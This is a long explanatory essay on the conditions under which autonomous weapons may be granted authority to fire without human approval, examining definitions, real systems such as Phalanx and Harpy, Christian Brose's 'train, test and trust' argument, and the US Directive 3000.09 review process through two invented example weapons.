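# When may a weapon fire without human approval? Training, testing and trust as conditions for autonomous firing authority

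## What firing authority is, and which weapons already have some

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Warships have carried defensive guns that can do this since the 1980s, and by the early 1990s an Israeli drone could find and attack radars this way. Both sides in the war in Ukraine are now experimenting with cheap drones that use a camera and a small computer to pick out targets. Governments have argued about such weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining autonomous weapons.

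Much of the practical argument is about firing authority, which is permission to decide that a weapon attacks a particular target now. Armies grant it every day to sentries, pilots and artillery officers, always with conditions. People disagree about what conditions, if any, would qualify a machine for it. The American defence strategist Christian Brose thinks machines can earn the permission through training, testing and trust, much as soldiers do. The US government relies on official review. Some people would base the decision on combat results, and others would allow autonomous attacks only against certain targets in certain places. Still others want a person to make the decision every time.

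### The step in dispute

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to attacking it the kill chain. Someone or something detects an object, identifies it, tracks it, chooses it for attack, picks a weapon, fires, and checks the result. Software already helps with nearly all of these steps, and most of that help is uncontroversial. Firing authority is not at issue when a missile steers itself around a hill or a program sorts drone footage for an analyst. The dispute is about letting software decide to attack a particular object at a particular moment.

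The official definitions are based on the same step. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage" targets without an operator. (The White House ordered an update of the directive in June 2026.) The Geneva experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, uses "identify, select, and engage". Read strictly, the addition of "identify" would exclude a weapon that chooses among objects a person has already identified.

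A person can exercise firing authority over a single target. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a typical drone strike in Ukraine, in which three to six people operate one drone and a commander among them decides whether to attack. A person can also approve a class of targets in an area, such as any tank in a particular valley for the next half hour. The commander then has reason to think tanks are there but does not know which one the weapon will hit. Finally, a person can switch on a weapon that waits for a target. There may be no target at that moment, so the decision depends on a prediction about what will appear.

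Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. This distinction is harder to apply when the tanks move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the case of a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a formation seen twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether a person has still selected the targets if the drones now search the area for single tanks. The same weapon, with the same software, may have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in mid-flight.

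The Geneva draft is firmer about classes of target. A weapon can still meet its definition when an operator has set the target's parameters. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained as the talks neared agreement that a weapon meets the definition if a person names a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most public discussion uses a simpler vocabulary. A human "in the loop" gives approval, which is a decision to allow one particular attack before it happens. A human "on the loop" supervises, which means watching the weapon and being able to stop it, but the weapon can fire without approval. When the human is "out of the loop", there is no approval or supervision. Just Security roughly equates the first label with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second with its "operator-supervised" autonomous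 ones. Outlook India points out in a survey of the field that these labels are not agreed legal classes.

Officials also use the labels loosely. Gregory Allen reports in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements wrongly claimed that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was still correcting the same belief three years later. In 2026 a Pentagon official again assured reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The occasion, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, was a new US targeting doctrine that describes an expected shift to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

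A bigger problem with the labels is that they leave out a lot, including what approval involves. Ukraine's defence ministry describes an interceptor drone whose operator selects an incoming attack drone and orders the engagement. The interceptor then carries out the rest of the engagement itself. That operator is "in the loop", but so are an officer who approves a strike after watching a house for two days and an officer who has four seconds to accept a machine's suggestion. The two officers differ in how long they have to decide and in what they can see besides the machine's output.

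Supervision varies just as widely, and the power to stop an attack matters most. Under the US directive, a weapon counts as operator-supervised only if operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Operators cannot do that if they need five seconds to notice a mistake and the gun destroys its target in three, or if the enemy has jammed their radio link to the weapon.

Even "out of the loop" covers very different cases. A commander may map every radar in a district and then launch a weapon that attacks only radars, or may send drones over a front line to hit whatever moves.

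Bondar and Mande argue that command software, which merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones, will soon be able to select targets without a person. Someone who inspected only the drone would see that it flies to an assigned target, but not that no human had assigned it. Bondar and Mande want the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the software as well. That seems right, because firing authority sits wherever the decision is made, which may be outside the weapon itself.

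### Weapons that already fire without approval

Homing missiles have relatively little firing authority. A person chooses the target and launches a "fire and forget" missile, which then steers itself. Some versions find the target only after launch. The US directive still counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile, because a seeker fired into a crowded strait may home in on a ship that nobody chose.

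Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun that US and allied warships carry as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires and checks for a hit by itself, because a missile skimming the waves may hit only seconds after it is detected. Aegis, the combat system of larger US warships, controls longer-range interceptors. Its crew can write rules in advance about the speed, height, course and position of a threat, and in the automatic setting the system fires at any threat that fits them unless someone intervenes. Both weapons have firing authority under supervision. This has caused little outcry, and Allen notes that dozens of militaries use missile defences of this kind. The targets are objects rather than people, the sea around a ship is fairly empty, and the crew's own lives depend on the defence working.

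Loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then dive onto a target, range across the whole scale. The Israeli Harpy is the clearest autonomous case. Allen writes that in its autonomous mode it can circle for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and then it attacks the source. It needs no machine learning for this. The main safeguard is that few things other than an air-defence radar emit similar signals, but the Harpy cannot tell from the signal who is near the antenna.

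Other munitions can do more on their own than their users allow. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep chasing a selected target after losing the radio link, but an operator flew them until the final dive. The Altius, from the US company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to attack. The Altius therefore has the capacity to attack on its own but not the authority. An army could grant that authority with an order and perhaps a software setting, which is one reason inspectors can learn little about a weapon's authority from its hardware.

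| Weapon | What a person decides | What is left to the machine | Chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile | The target | Steering to it | Usually none after launch |
| Altius, as reportedly used | Each attack | Search and recognition | Good, while the link holds |
| Phalanx or Aegis in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and under what rules | Which incoming object to hit, and when | Seconds |
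| Harpy in autonomous mode | The area and the radar types | Which radar to hit, and when | No approval needed for the attack |

Reports of newer drones that attack people or vehicles on their own are harder to judge, because nearly everyone describing them supports a side in the conflict or has a product to sell. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces without a data link. Some analysts took this to mean the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a single test near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters with instructions to destroy everything they met killed two Russian soldiers. Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U drone autonomous. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but some pages later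 they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Such attacks have probably happened, in small numbers.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented recent case is the Russian drone attack of 6 July 2026 on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to *NYT* (2026), a summary by the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza, a New York Times investigation of the attack relied on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. In their reconstruction, operators programmed the drone to fly to the station, and near the end of the flight its software chose the object to hit, probably propane tanks.

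The drones had no antennas for an operator's signals, and the group of about six was not transmitting, which rules out an ordinary remote pilot. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without antennas could simply be following a programmed route, so this evidence does not show that the drone chose anything. The case for autonomy rests on the unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, where Ukrainian specialists found terrain images for navigation and code that, they say, showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. Reporters saw such computers in two other drones that had failed to explode. The article does not mention the wreckage of the drone that killed three people, and Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

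If the reconstruction is correct, whether the weapon was autonomous depends on what the target was. If the target was the station, a person selected it and the software only refined the point of impact, much as a homing missile does. If the target was a propane tank, the operators chose the place and the type of object, and the software chose which tank to hit. Under the Geneva wording, the weapon would probably count as autonomous. Under the US directive, a lawyer could still argue that the operators had selected a specific group of targets, the tanks at one named station. It would help to know whether the drone would have dived on a similar tank in a yard down the road, but the published findings do not settle that.

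On balance "autonomous" is the better word, but the drone's authority was limited to selecting an object to attack at a site that a person had chosen. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that the deaths occurred without a human in the loop. That is fair for the last seconds, but it leaves out the decision that most endangered civilians, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The drone apparently never reached the tanks, since The Insider reports that it failed to get around a neighbouring building and exploded there. The strike is therefore evidence that armies are letting software choose which object to attack, but it is poor evidence of how well the software chooses.

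### Two invented weapons

Real cases come with missing facts, so two invented ones will be useful from here on.

The first is a gun that defends an air base against drones. Its radar detects small attack drones at 3 kilometres, a distance they cover in a minute at 50 metres a second. The gun can hit them only in the last 1.5 kilometres, which takes them 30 seconds to cross. That is enough time for a person to check the camera picture and approve firing on one drone, but if twenty arrive together, the person has only a second and a half for each. An operator at a console can stop the gun at any moment. The base's own drones fly home through the same air, a medical helicopter sometimes crosses it, and stray rounds could land on houses beyond the fence.

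The second is a loitering munition that hunts armoured vehicles. A brigade launches it towards tanks that a reconnaissance drone saw twenty minutes ago. It is allowed to search a 10-kilometre by 10-kilometre square for up to an hour, and the nearest edge of the square is 2 kilometres from a town. Jamming cuts the radio link soon after launch, so nobody can approve an attack or call one off. The munition's camera can recognise vehicles from about 1 kilometre away, which *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, gives as the average in combat. The tanks have scattered by now. The square also contains tractors, a bus, an armoured ambulance and a tank whose crew is trying to surrender.

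### What a threshold has to state

A threshold is what must be true before a weapon gets a given level of firing authority. A usable threshold specifies the authority granted, its operating limits (targets, area, time, conditions, number of attacks), and the evidence required. For example, the base gun might be allowed to fire at uncrewed aircraft without approval while an operator watches, but only in the last 1.5 kilometres, during an alert, and outside the helicopter's corridor. The evidence required might be trials with friendly drones and a helicopter in the air.

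If one part is missing, the others mean little. The claim that the vehicle hunter recognises tanks correctly 98 times in 100 is only about evidence, and it could be true on an empty training range but false beside a town full of tractors. Changing one part can also compensate for weakness in another. If the evidence for the vehicle hunter is weak, its owners can shrink the square, move it away from the town and allow ten minutes instead of an hour. They can also withhold the authority and require a person to approve each attack, but then they can't use the weapon when the link is jammed.

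## Brose's case: machines can earn authority as soldiers do

Christian Brose was staff director of the US Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain. He is now president of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons and the software that controls them, so he stands to gain if armies accept his argument. His book *The Kill Chain* (2020) is mainly about why the American military buys too few weapons at too high a price, and little of it concerns firing authority. Mitchell White, a former US Army officer, complained in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kill Chain* that Brose gives only a few paragraphs to the ethics of remote warfare, and uses them to present it as more ethical than the current approach. Brose has since given more detail in interviews.

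### From delegation to trust

In a conversation with the defence analyst Bryan Clark, available as Clark's *The Kill Chain* (2020), Brose argues that autonomy is a relationship between a human who delegates a task and whoever or whatever receives it. He therefore objects to treating autonomous systems as a kind of object. On this view, asking whether a drone is autonomous in itself makes as little sense as asking whether a lieutenant is. A lieutenant's autonomy depends on how much the captain lets the lieutenant do without checking back.

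Militaries routinely delegate decisions. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and what limits to respect, and leaves most other decisions to them. Militaries also delegate to machines, and Brose gives Phalanx and Aegis as examples.

Brose told Clark that before humans delegate a military task, they set clear parameters for it and train and test the subordinate who will perform it. This is how they come to trust the subordinate with that task. He sees no reason to evaluate intelligent machines differently from people, or from the simpler machines that armed forces have long relied on, so the same process can settle what an intelligent machine is allowed to do.

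Brose made nearly the same argument six years later in *Our Military Is Built for the Wrong Century*, a New York Times interview with Douthat (2026). He said the military would train these machines to do very specific things and test whether they do them effectively, repeatedly and predictably, and that trust would grow out of this work.

This approach is attractive partly because it avoids an all-or-nothing choice. A machine can start with a little authority, then get more if it does well or lose it if it does badly. People can use this approach without settling whether a machine "really" makes decisions.

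The precedent is weaker than it looks, though. In a passage of the book quoted in Isegoria's *Lethal autonomous weapons have existed for a long time* (2022), Brose writes that the decision to trust these two weapons was "born of necessity", because human crews were unlikely to react fast enough. Testing surely mattered, but the navy also risked losing a ship if it didn't use an automatic gun, and people facing that risk accept less proof. Users of the vehicle hunter described earlier rarely face such a risk, since they can usually let a tank go and look for it again later.

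Brose also argues that the human alternative to machines is not very good. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article reprinted by Al Majalla, he predicts that intelligent machines will probably become better than "a scared 19-year-old" at telling tanks from other vehicles. At the time, he thought the greater danger was that Americans would trust machines too little, while China and Russia pressed ahead with fewer ethical concerns. His comparison with the 19-year-old implies that a machine should do better than the soldier who would otherwise have the job. But it covers only the ability to recognise a tank, which is different from the ability to notice that its crew has given up.

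### Human command, machine control

Brose calls the arrangement he wants "human command, machine control", which is also the title of a chapter in the book. He prefers this phrase to the Pentagon's usual "manned-unmanned teaming" because he thinks a team suggests equals, and he wants the human to be plainly in charge. He credits the phrase to Clark and Dan Patt. In the 2020 conversation he quotes it as "human command and machine teaming", but Clark had just said "machine control". Clark and Patt also wrote *Mosaic Warfare* with Harrison Schramm (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a report on using AI and autonomous systems in what they call decision-centric operations.

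Brose explained the distinction between command and control at more length in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Serious or Not*. Command means setting the objective and the "left and right limits" within which subordinates may act. Control means directing particular actions inside those limits. Commanders usually leave control to subordinates, give the ones they trust more room, and occasionally take control themselves when something is especially important. Brose calls this delegation a "massive superpower" of the American military and would extend it to robots.

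In the case of the vehicle hunter, the brigade commander exercises command by deciding to attack the tank formation and setting the square, the hour and the type of target. The munition handles control, which includes planning its route, steering and searching. The disputed choice, which tank to attack, could count as either command or control, so the distinction by itself does not settle who should have firing authority.

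In the same interview, Brose said he wants a human, with help from sensors and machine learning, to decide whether "some object on the battlefield" is a legitimate military target. He also wants a human to decide whether to act against it. He thinks armed forces can automate most of the rest of the process.

This could mean two things. If the human has to judge the particular object, Brose is asking for human approval of each attack, and the vehicle hunter cannot fire once jamming has cut its link. If the human only has to judge a class of objects, such as any tank in the square, the human can make both decisions before launch and the munition has firing authority. The words "some object" suggest the first reading. Brose also told ChinaTalk that a human would make the final decision, and that he was not sure people were ready to leave the distinction between civilian and military targets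 to robots. But he then said that a commander would delegate much more in defence, and that armed forces could relax the rules for machines inside an area they had declared a battlefield. Neither point makes much sense if a person still has to approve every attack.

Some people inside the US defence establishment would welcome the second reading. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that an AI's request to approve or veto a specific strike comes far too late in the process, so human choices have to enter earlier. Brose's command stage is one place to put them. But an earlier choice is made with less information. The brigade commander who approves "any tank in the square" does not know that one crew will try to surrender forty minutes later.

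### What has changed since the book

In 2020 Brose was reluctant to take the argument as far as it seemed to lead. Edgar Palomino notes in American University's *Book Review* that the book describes the use of "killer robots" as "neither expected nor wanted", even though it also holds that commanders can train, test and trust intelligent machines. The 2019 article similarly calls for forces that are autonomous only as far as is ethically acceptable.

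By May 2026 Brose was talking about such weapons as a real prospect. When Douthat asked where the moral line lay for letting robots kill people, Brose replied that a machine sent out to hunt targets and decide for itself what to shoot would face a "far higher bar" than one defending people against incoming missiles. He said that defence protects lives and that humans may be too slow to do it. Douthat then asked whether people might stay in the kill chain only as a rubber stamp for the machine. Brose said he could "absolutely" imagine building lethal autonomous weapons and using them that way in an area the military had warned everyone to stay out of. He had already proposed such areas in 2019, and the later section on limits discusses how much protection they give.

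Brose has also become clearer about who is responsible. He says the company supplies the weapon and does not get a veto over its use. He criticised the AI company Anthropic, which had clashed with the Pentagon over how the military might use its models, and said that a firm unwilling to trust the government should do other work. In his view, elected representatives decide what the weapons are for. He accepts that their decisions will change with circumstances, and mentions that hardly anyone would have supported the atomic bomb as an ethical weapon a few years before the Second World War. This means that the limits on a machine's authority could loosen in a long war even if the machine had not earned more authority.

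Anduril is building what Brose calls a robotic fighter jet for the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. The jet has no pilot, and several are meant to accompany each pilot of a crewed fighter, at a fraction of the cost of an F-35. In an interview recorded in April for the Hoover Institution (2026), Brose said that the jet went from design to first flight in 556 days and was entering production that week. He said it can find targets and act against them "if directed by human beings", and that the technology would allow a fully autonomous weapon. Like Anduril's Altius drone, the jet can therefore do more than it is authorised to do.

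Brose does not think the jet is ready for more. He told the Hoover Institution that its AI is fairly rudimentary compared with the chatbots people use every day, because a weapon calls for so much care. He compared it to a newly qualified pilot with few hours in the cockpit, who does not get the most complex long-range bombing missions, though he admitted the comparison might be a terrible one. He told Douthat that he wants the human pilot physically close to the robotic jets, where jamming is less likely to cut the connection, and called this necessary for using them ethically. But he expects rapid change. Large language models already let people give such an aircraft orders by voice, as they would a human wingman.

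Brose acknowledged to Douthat that the machines often fail. Douthat listed several reported problems at Anduril: Ukraine had stopped using some of its drones after battlefield failures, a test in Oregon had started a 22-acre fire, and an engine had failed on a prototype of the jet. Brose disputed the engine story, but said the company fails every day, which is why it has about 330,000 acres of test ranges. He said no company's product had worked perfectly when first used in Ukraine, and those that came close had stopped working a week or some months later. He called autonomous systems "very finicky" and said they perceive the world differently in a new environment and need some retraining there.

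Brose told ChinaTalk that countries will delegate more to machines if it brings a military advantage, and that China would be especially willing because its leaders distrust armed subordinates with opinions of their own. This prediction fits poorly with his argument that machines can earn authority as soldiers do, since such an army would be giving machines authority for being unlike soldiers.

### Training a model, a recruit and a unit

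The analogy with soldiers holds only if a commander can learn roughly the same things about a machine from training and testing as about a person. Brose mostly takes this for granted.

Earning authority as soldiers do is harder for machines than the word "training" suggests, because machines and soldiers learn differently. To train a recognition model, engineers show it many labelled pictures, measure how far its answers are from the labels, and adjust its internal numbers to reduce the difference. They repeat this until errors are rare. The resulting model does well on pictures that resemble the ones it learned from. A recruit learning to recognise tanks also looks at pictures, but an instructor explains what a tank is for, why an ambulance has protection and what to do when in doubt. A soldier who moves from a desert to a forest does not have to relearn what a tank looks like, but by Brose's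 own account a machine sometimes does.

Retraining can also alter a model's behavior in situations the engineers were not trying to change, which makes its earlier successes weaker evidence of what it will do next. A refresher course doesn't raise the same doubt about a sergeant with ten good years behind her, because she is still the same person.

The best reply is that the commander should trust the whole unit, including its people. When a unit receives a new weapon, its members also train, learning when the weapon fails, how to spot the signs and when to switch it off. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College, argues that armed forces should focus less on a model's reliability by itself and more on how it fits into the team that uses it. This approach would suit Brose, who often mentions helping operators to build trust. It would also make the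 base gun easier to justify, because its operator can learn over many nights which birds and friendly drones confuse it.

The unit's experience with its weapon helps less with the vehicle hunter, which operates alone once jamming cuts its link. That experience can improve only the decision to launch. An article on delegation in War on the Rocks attributes quick decisions in a unit partly to tacit knowledge that soldiers build by training and rehearsing together, and adds that this knowledge is always tied to a context. If the software changes every few weeks, the unit has to keep spending time relearning what its weapon will do.

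### Many copies of one subordinate

Munitions with the same software don't vary as individual soldiers do, so an army that trusts a thousand of them is, for many purposes, trusting one.

Suppose twenty soldiers each look at an armoured ambulance, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of mistaking it for a combat vehicle. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent, and the chance that all twenty are wrong is practically zero. Now suppose twenty munitions carry the same model, which misreads 2 per cent of such scenes, and receive the same picture. They will all give the same answer, so there is a 2 per cent chance that all twenty are wrong and a 98 per cent chance that none is. The average number of mistakes is 0.4 in both cases, so a test that measured only the average would show no difference between the soldiers and the machines.

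Copies of the same munition do not always make the same mistake, because they view a vehicle from different angles. Soldiers also share some mistakes, because they hear the same briefing and rumours. Shared mistakes are still a larger problem for the machines, since an enemy who discovers what fools one copy can use it against all of them.

Copies share corrections too. Engineers who find the fault can fix it everywhere with one update, whereas no army can cure a bad habit in every soldier overnight. This is an advantage for the machines if somebody notices the fault. The operator at the air base sees what the gun shoots down. But a vehicle hunter destroys itself when it attacks, with its link already jammed, and its owners may not find out what it hit for days, if ever. They could release a few at first, look at the results, and equip a mixed force with different models. This would be something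 like the probation that Brose's junior pilot serves, but for a software version rather than an individual aircraft.

### What a recruit already knows

Recruits arrive with about eighteen years of knowledge that no military test covers. They know that a man waving a white shirt from a turret is probably surrendering, that a tank on the back of a lorry is not about to shoot at anyone, and that injured people run towards a vehicle with a red cross. Because every recruit knows these things, a test for soldiers measures skills that vary between them, such as marksmanship or telling one tank from another. A machine could get full marks on the same test without knowing anything that recruits knew before they enlisted.

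I think this is the most serious problem for the analogy, because more testing of the usual kind does not remove it. Testers would have to write down what every adult knows about surrender, wounds, fear and play, then design trials to test it, and they would certainly leave things out.

Brose's best answer is that the machine would be trusted only to do "very specific things". It does not need to know what a white shirt means if its only job is to shoot down small uncrewed aircraft within 1.5 kilometres of a base. Soldiers' common sense is also less dependable than the objection assumes, since frightened or exhausted people shoot at things they would recognise on a calm day. And a commander can accept risks with an uncrewed machine that would be unacceptable with a person on board, so in principle the machine can wait longer before it fires.

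I think this answer works for the base gun. It mostly fails for the vehicle hunter, because that machine's square contains a bus, an ambulance and a surrendering crew, and its designers cannot narrow the task enough to make them irrelevant. If its owners chose an emptier square, the machine would be safer because of that human decision, and its training would have earned it less of its authority than Brose's account suggests.

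### Punishment

Armies can also delegate to soldiers because soldiers answer for what they do, and the prospect of punishment or guilt restrains them in a way it cannot restrain a munition. A soldier who shoots a prisoner may go to prison, and most soldiers would feel guilty even if nobody found out.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, replies that the law requires commanders to foresee what their weapons will do, but does not require the weapons to have intentions. Filler opens with a line from Hyman Rickover, the admiral who created the US Navy's nuclear fleet, that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. Filler's concern is unpredictability, because a commander cannot properly answer for effects that no one could have foreseen.

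This is a good reply, but it gives up part of the soldier analogy. It treats the machine as a weapon whose user is responsible, whereas Brose treats it as a subordinate who has earned some freedom to decide. The more freedom the machine has, the harder its choices are to foresee and the less well the comparison with an artillery shell fits. The later section on keeping a human decision discusses whether anyone can fairly bear responsibility in such cases.

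Punishment also has practical uses: it deters other soldiers and removes dangerous people from their posts. An army can similarly remove a dangerous machine by withdrawing its authority to fire, and can do this for every copy on the same day. Deterrence, however, would have to work on the people who build, test and launch the machine, since they are the ones who might be careless. Brose says that a company should bear the cost when it delivers late or its product underperforms, but he does not say what it should bear when a weapon that met its contract attacks a bus.

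### How much, against what, and who decides

Brose says a hunting weapon must clear a "far higher bar" than a defensive one, but he does not say whether that means five hundred faultless trials or fifty thousand, or how many of them the army must repeat after an update.

The standard is unclear too. Brose told Douthat that machines should perform effectively, repeatedly and predictably. Predictability cannot be enough, because a weapon that mistakes buses for troop carriers every time it rains is predictable. The 2019 comparison with a scared 19-year-old suggests that a machine only has to do better than a human. Suppose soldiers under fire wrongly attack 4 vehicles in 100 and the vehicle hunter wrongly attacks 3. The vehicle hunter does better than the soldiers but may still be far below the higher bar for offence. The comparison can also mislead, because cheap munitions can go where no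 commander would send soldiers. In those places, the alternative to a machine that is wrong 3 times in 100 may be no attack at all.

It is also unclear who judges whether a machine has earned authority. Anduril knows the most about its machines because it owns the ranges and runs the trials, but it also sells them. Operators have a kind of veto, since Brose expects them not to use an unreliable system, but research discussed later shows that they can also trust a machine too much. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes certifying systems before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress both know where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail.

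Brose relies on the Pentagon's existing process. He described its policy to Douthat as serious but broad, pointed out that it does not forbid automating the kill chain, and thought this was right. He expects military bureaucracies to be careful anyway, because they are conservative by nature and their own people's lives are at stake. If so, how strict the standard is depends on how the officials who review these weapons use the discretion the policy gives them.

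## Authority granted by official review: the US system

Many people think officials should decide whether a weapon may fire without human approval. In their view, an accountable institution should check the weapon against written criteria, and named officials should sign for it. Congress or a court can later ask those officials what they knew. Operators' trust in the weapon or success in its maker's trials would not be enough to grant that authority. Written criteria also make it harder to treat one company's weapon more leniently than another's.

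The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged in its 2021 final report that armed forces could use autonomous weapons lawfully if a human commander or operator authorised their use and engineers had designed and tested them properly. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that both conditions were met, and it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It wanted the United States to affirm that only a human can authorise a nuclear launch.

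The main procedures are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's order on autonomy in weapons. The deputy secretary of defense issued it in 2012, and a successor approved the current version in January 2023. Because it is internal policy rather than law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

### What every weapon must satisfy

Much of the directive, including its central requirement, applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Designers must build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is a weaker requirement than human approval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they need not control it manually. The brigade commander who picks the square,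 the hour and the type of target for the vehicle hunter may therefore have exercised enough judgement, although nobody will see which vehicle it hits.

The directive also requires verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the real task. Suppose the base gun's specification limits its fire to the last 1.5 kilometres. Engineers verify the gun by showing that it keeps to this limit in every mode, and validate it by finding out whether the limit keeps stray rounds off the houses beyond the fence. Engineers also run developmental tests to find faults, and ordinary military users then try the weapon under realistic conditions in operational tests.

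Together with training and doctrine, this work has to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as expected against an enemy who adapts. The base gun's testers would have to let the attackers experiment, for example by following the base's own drones home, instead of just flying twenty drones straight at the gun.

The Pentagon must also have sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off or get more input from an operator. Jamming rules out operator input for the vehicle-hunting munition, so it must break off when the hour ends or when it leaves the square. If the enemy is also interfering with satellite navigation, the munition may have the wrong position and fail to detect that it has left the square.

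The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise failures and their consequences. The directive's glossary defines failure broadly, to include human error, decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations, so a manufacturer can't excuse an attack on a bus by pointing to an enemy trick. In the same entry, the Department of Defense explains that "minimise" means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not reducing the risk as far as possible. This is reasonable, because any weapon that can attack might attack the wrong target. But the directive gives no figure for how many unintended engagements are acceptable, so somebody has to decide.

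After troops receive the weapon, any change to it must go through appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. The directive describes part of this requirement in terms of the system's operating states. The base gun, for example, might have states for searching, tracking and firing, with rules for moving between them. If an update adds a state, the Pentagon's test office can require a study of how the gun behaves in it. If an update lets the gun go from tracking to firing without first checking the helicopter's corridor, the whole system may need a new operational test.

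These terms suit hand-written rules better than they suit a trained recognition model. Retraining the vehicle hunter on pictures of snow-covered tanks may change how it classifies ambulances without changing any of its states or transitions. The general duty to test changes covers such an update, but testers have to judge how much testing is appropriate. The drafters evidently expected frequent updates, because they also required tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram an AI system quickly, though slow retesting would reduce the benefit.

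The directive also requires each service to certify that operators know the system's capabilities and can use it with appropriate judgement, and to keep its training and doctrine under review. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. Commanders may use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing, certification and training, so good results on an empty desert range would not justify launching the vehicle hunter beside a town.

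### Who signs, and which weapons are exempt

Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Three officials must all approve the weapon each time. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A working group that includes lawyers and testers supports them.

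The early review covers design and plans. Officials verify that the design allows for human judgement, that the targeting logic and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and that the test plans are strict enough given the harm an unintended engagement could cause. The later review covers what the system and its users have shown they can do. By then, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, engineers must have proved that they can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and a monitoring regime must be in place. Lawyers complete a preliminary legal review for the early stage and a full one for the later stage.

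The first review is required before formal development, so a service can do a good deal of research and early design without it. The second is required before any operational use of a weapon, including a prototype, so a service cannot avoid it by calling a combat deployment an experiment. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval.

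Four kinds of weapons are exempt from this review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no intended autonomous mode. Defensive weapons that an operator supervises are exempt if they attack only equipment, not people, and only to stop urgent or massed attacks on a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle or ship. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disabling its electronics.

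The exemptions for defence closely match how navies use Phalanx and Aegis, so the directive allowed for weapons the military already trusted. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. Pentagon guidance is also meant to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. But the services submit the weapons they think need a senior review, and the working group advises on this only when asked. A programme manager with a deadline has an obvious reason to conclude that an exemption applies.

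The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, if any of the four officials who take part in the reviews requests it. The waiver covers the senior review and its checklist, but the separate rules on testing and legal review still apply. The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require the officials to review the weapon afterwards. Urgent need will be easiest to argue in wartime, when an army would also most want a weapon like the vehicle hunter.

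### The two invented weapons under the directive

The base gun needs no senior review because an operator watches it and can stop it, its targets are drones, and it protects a staffed base from massed attack. It would go through the ordinary approval process. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to speed up that process for counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

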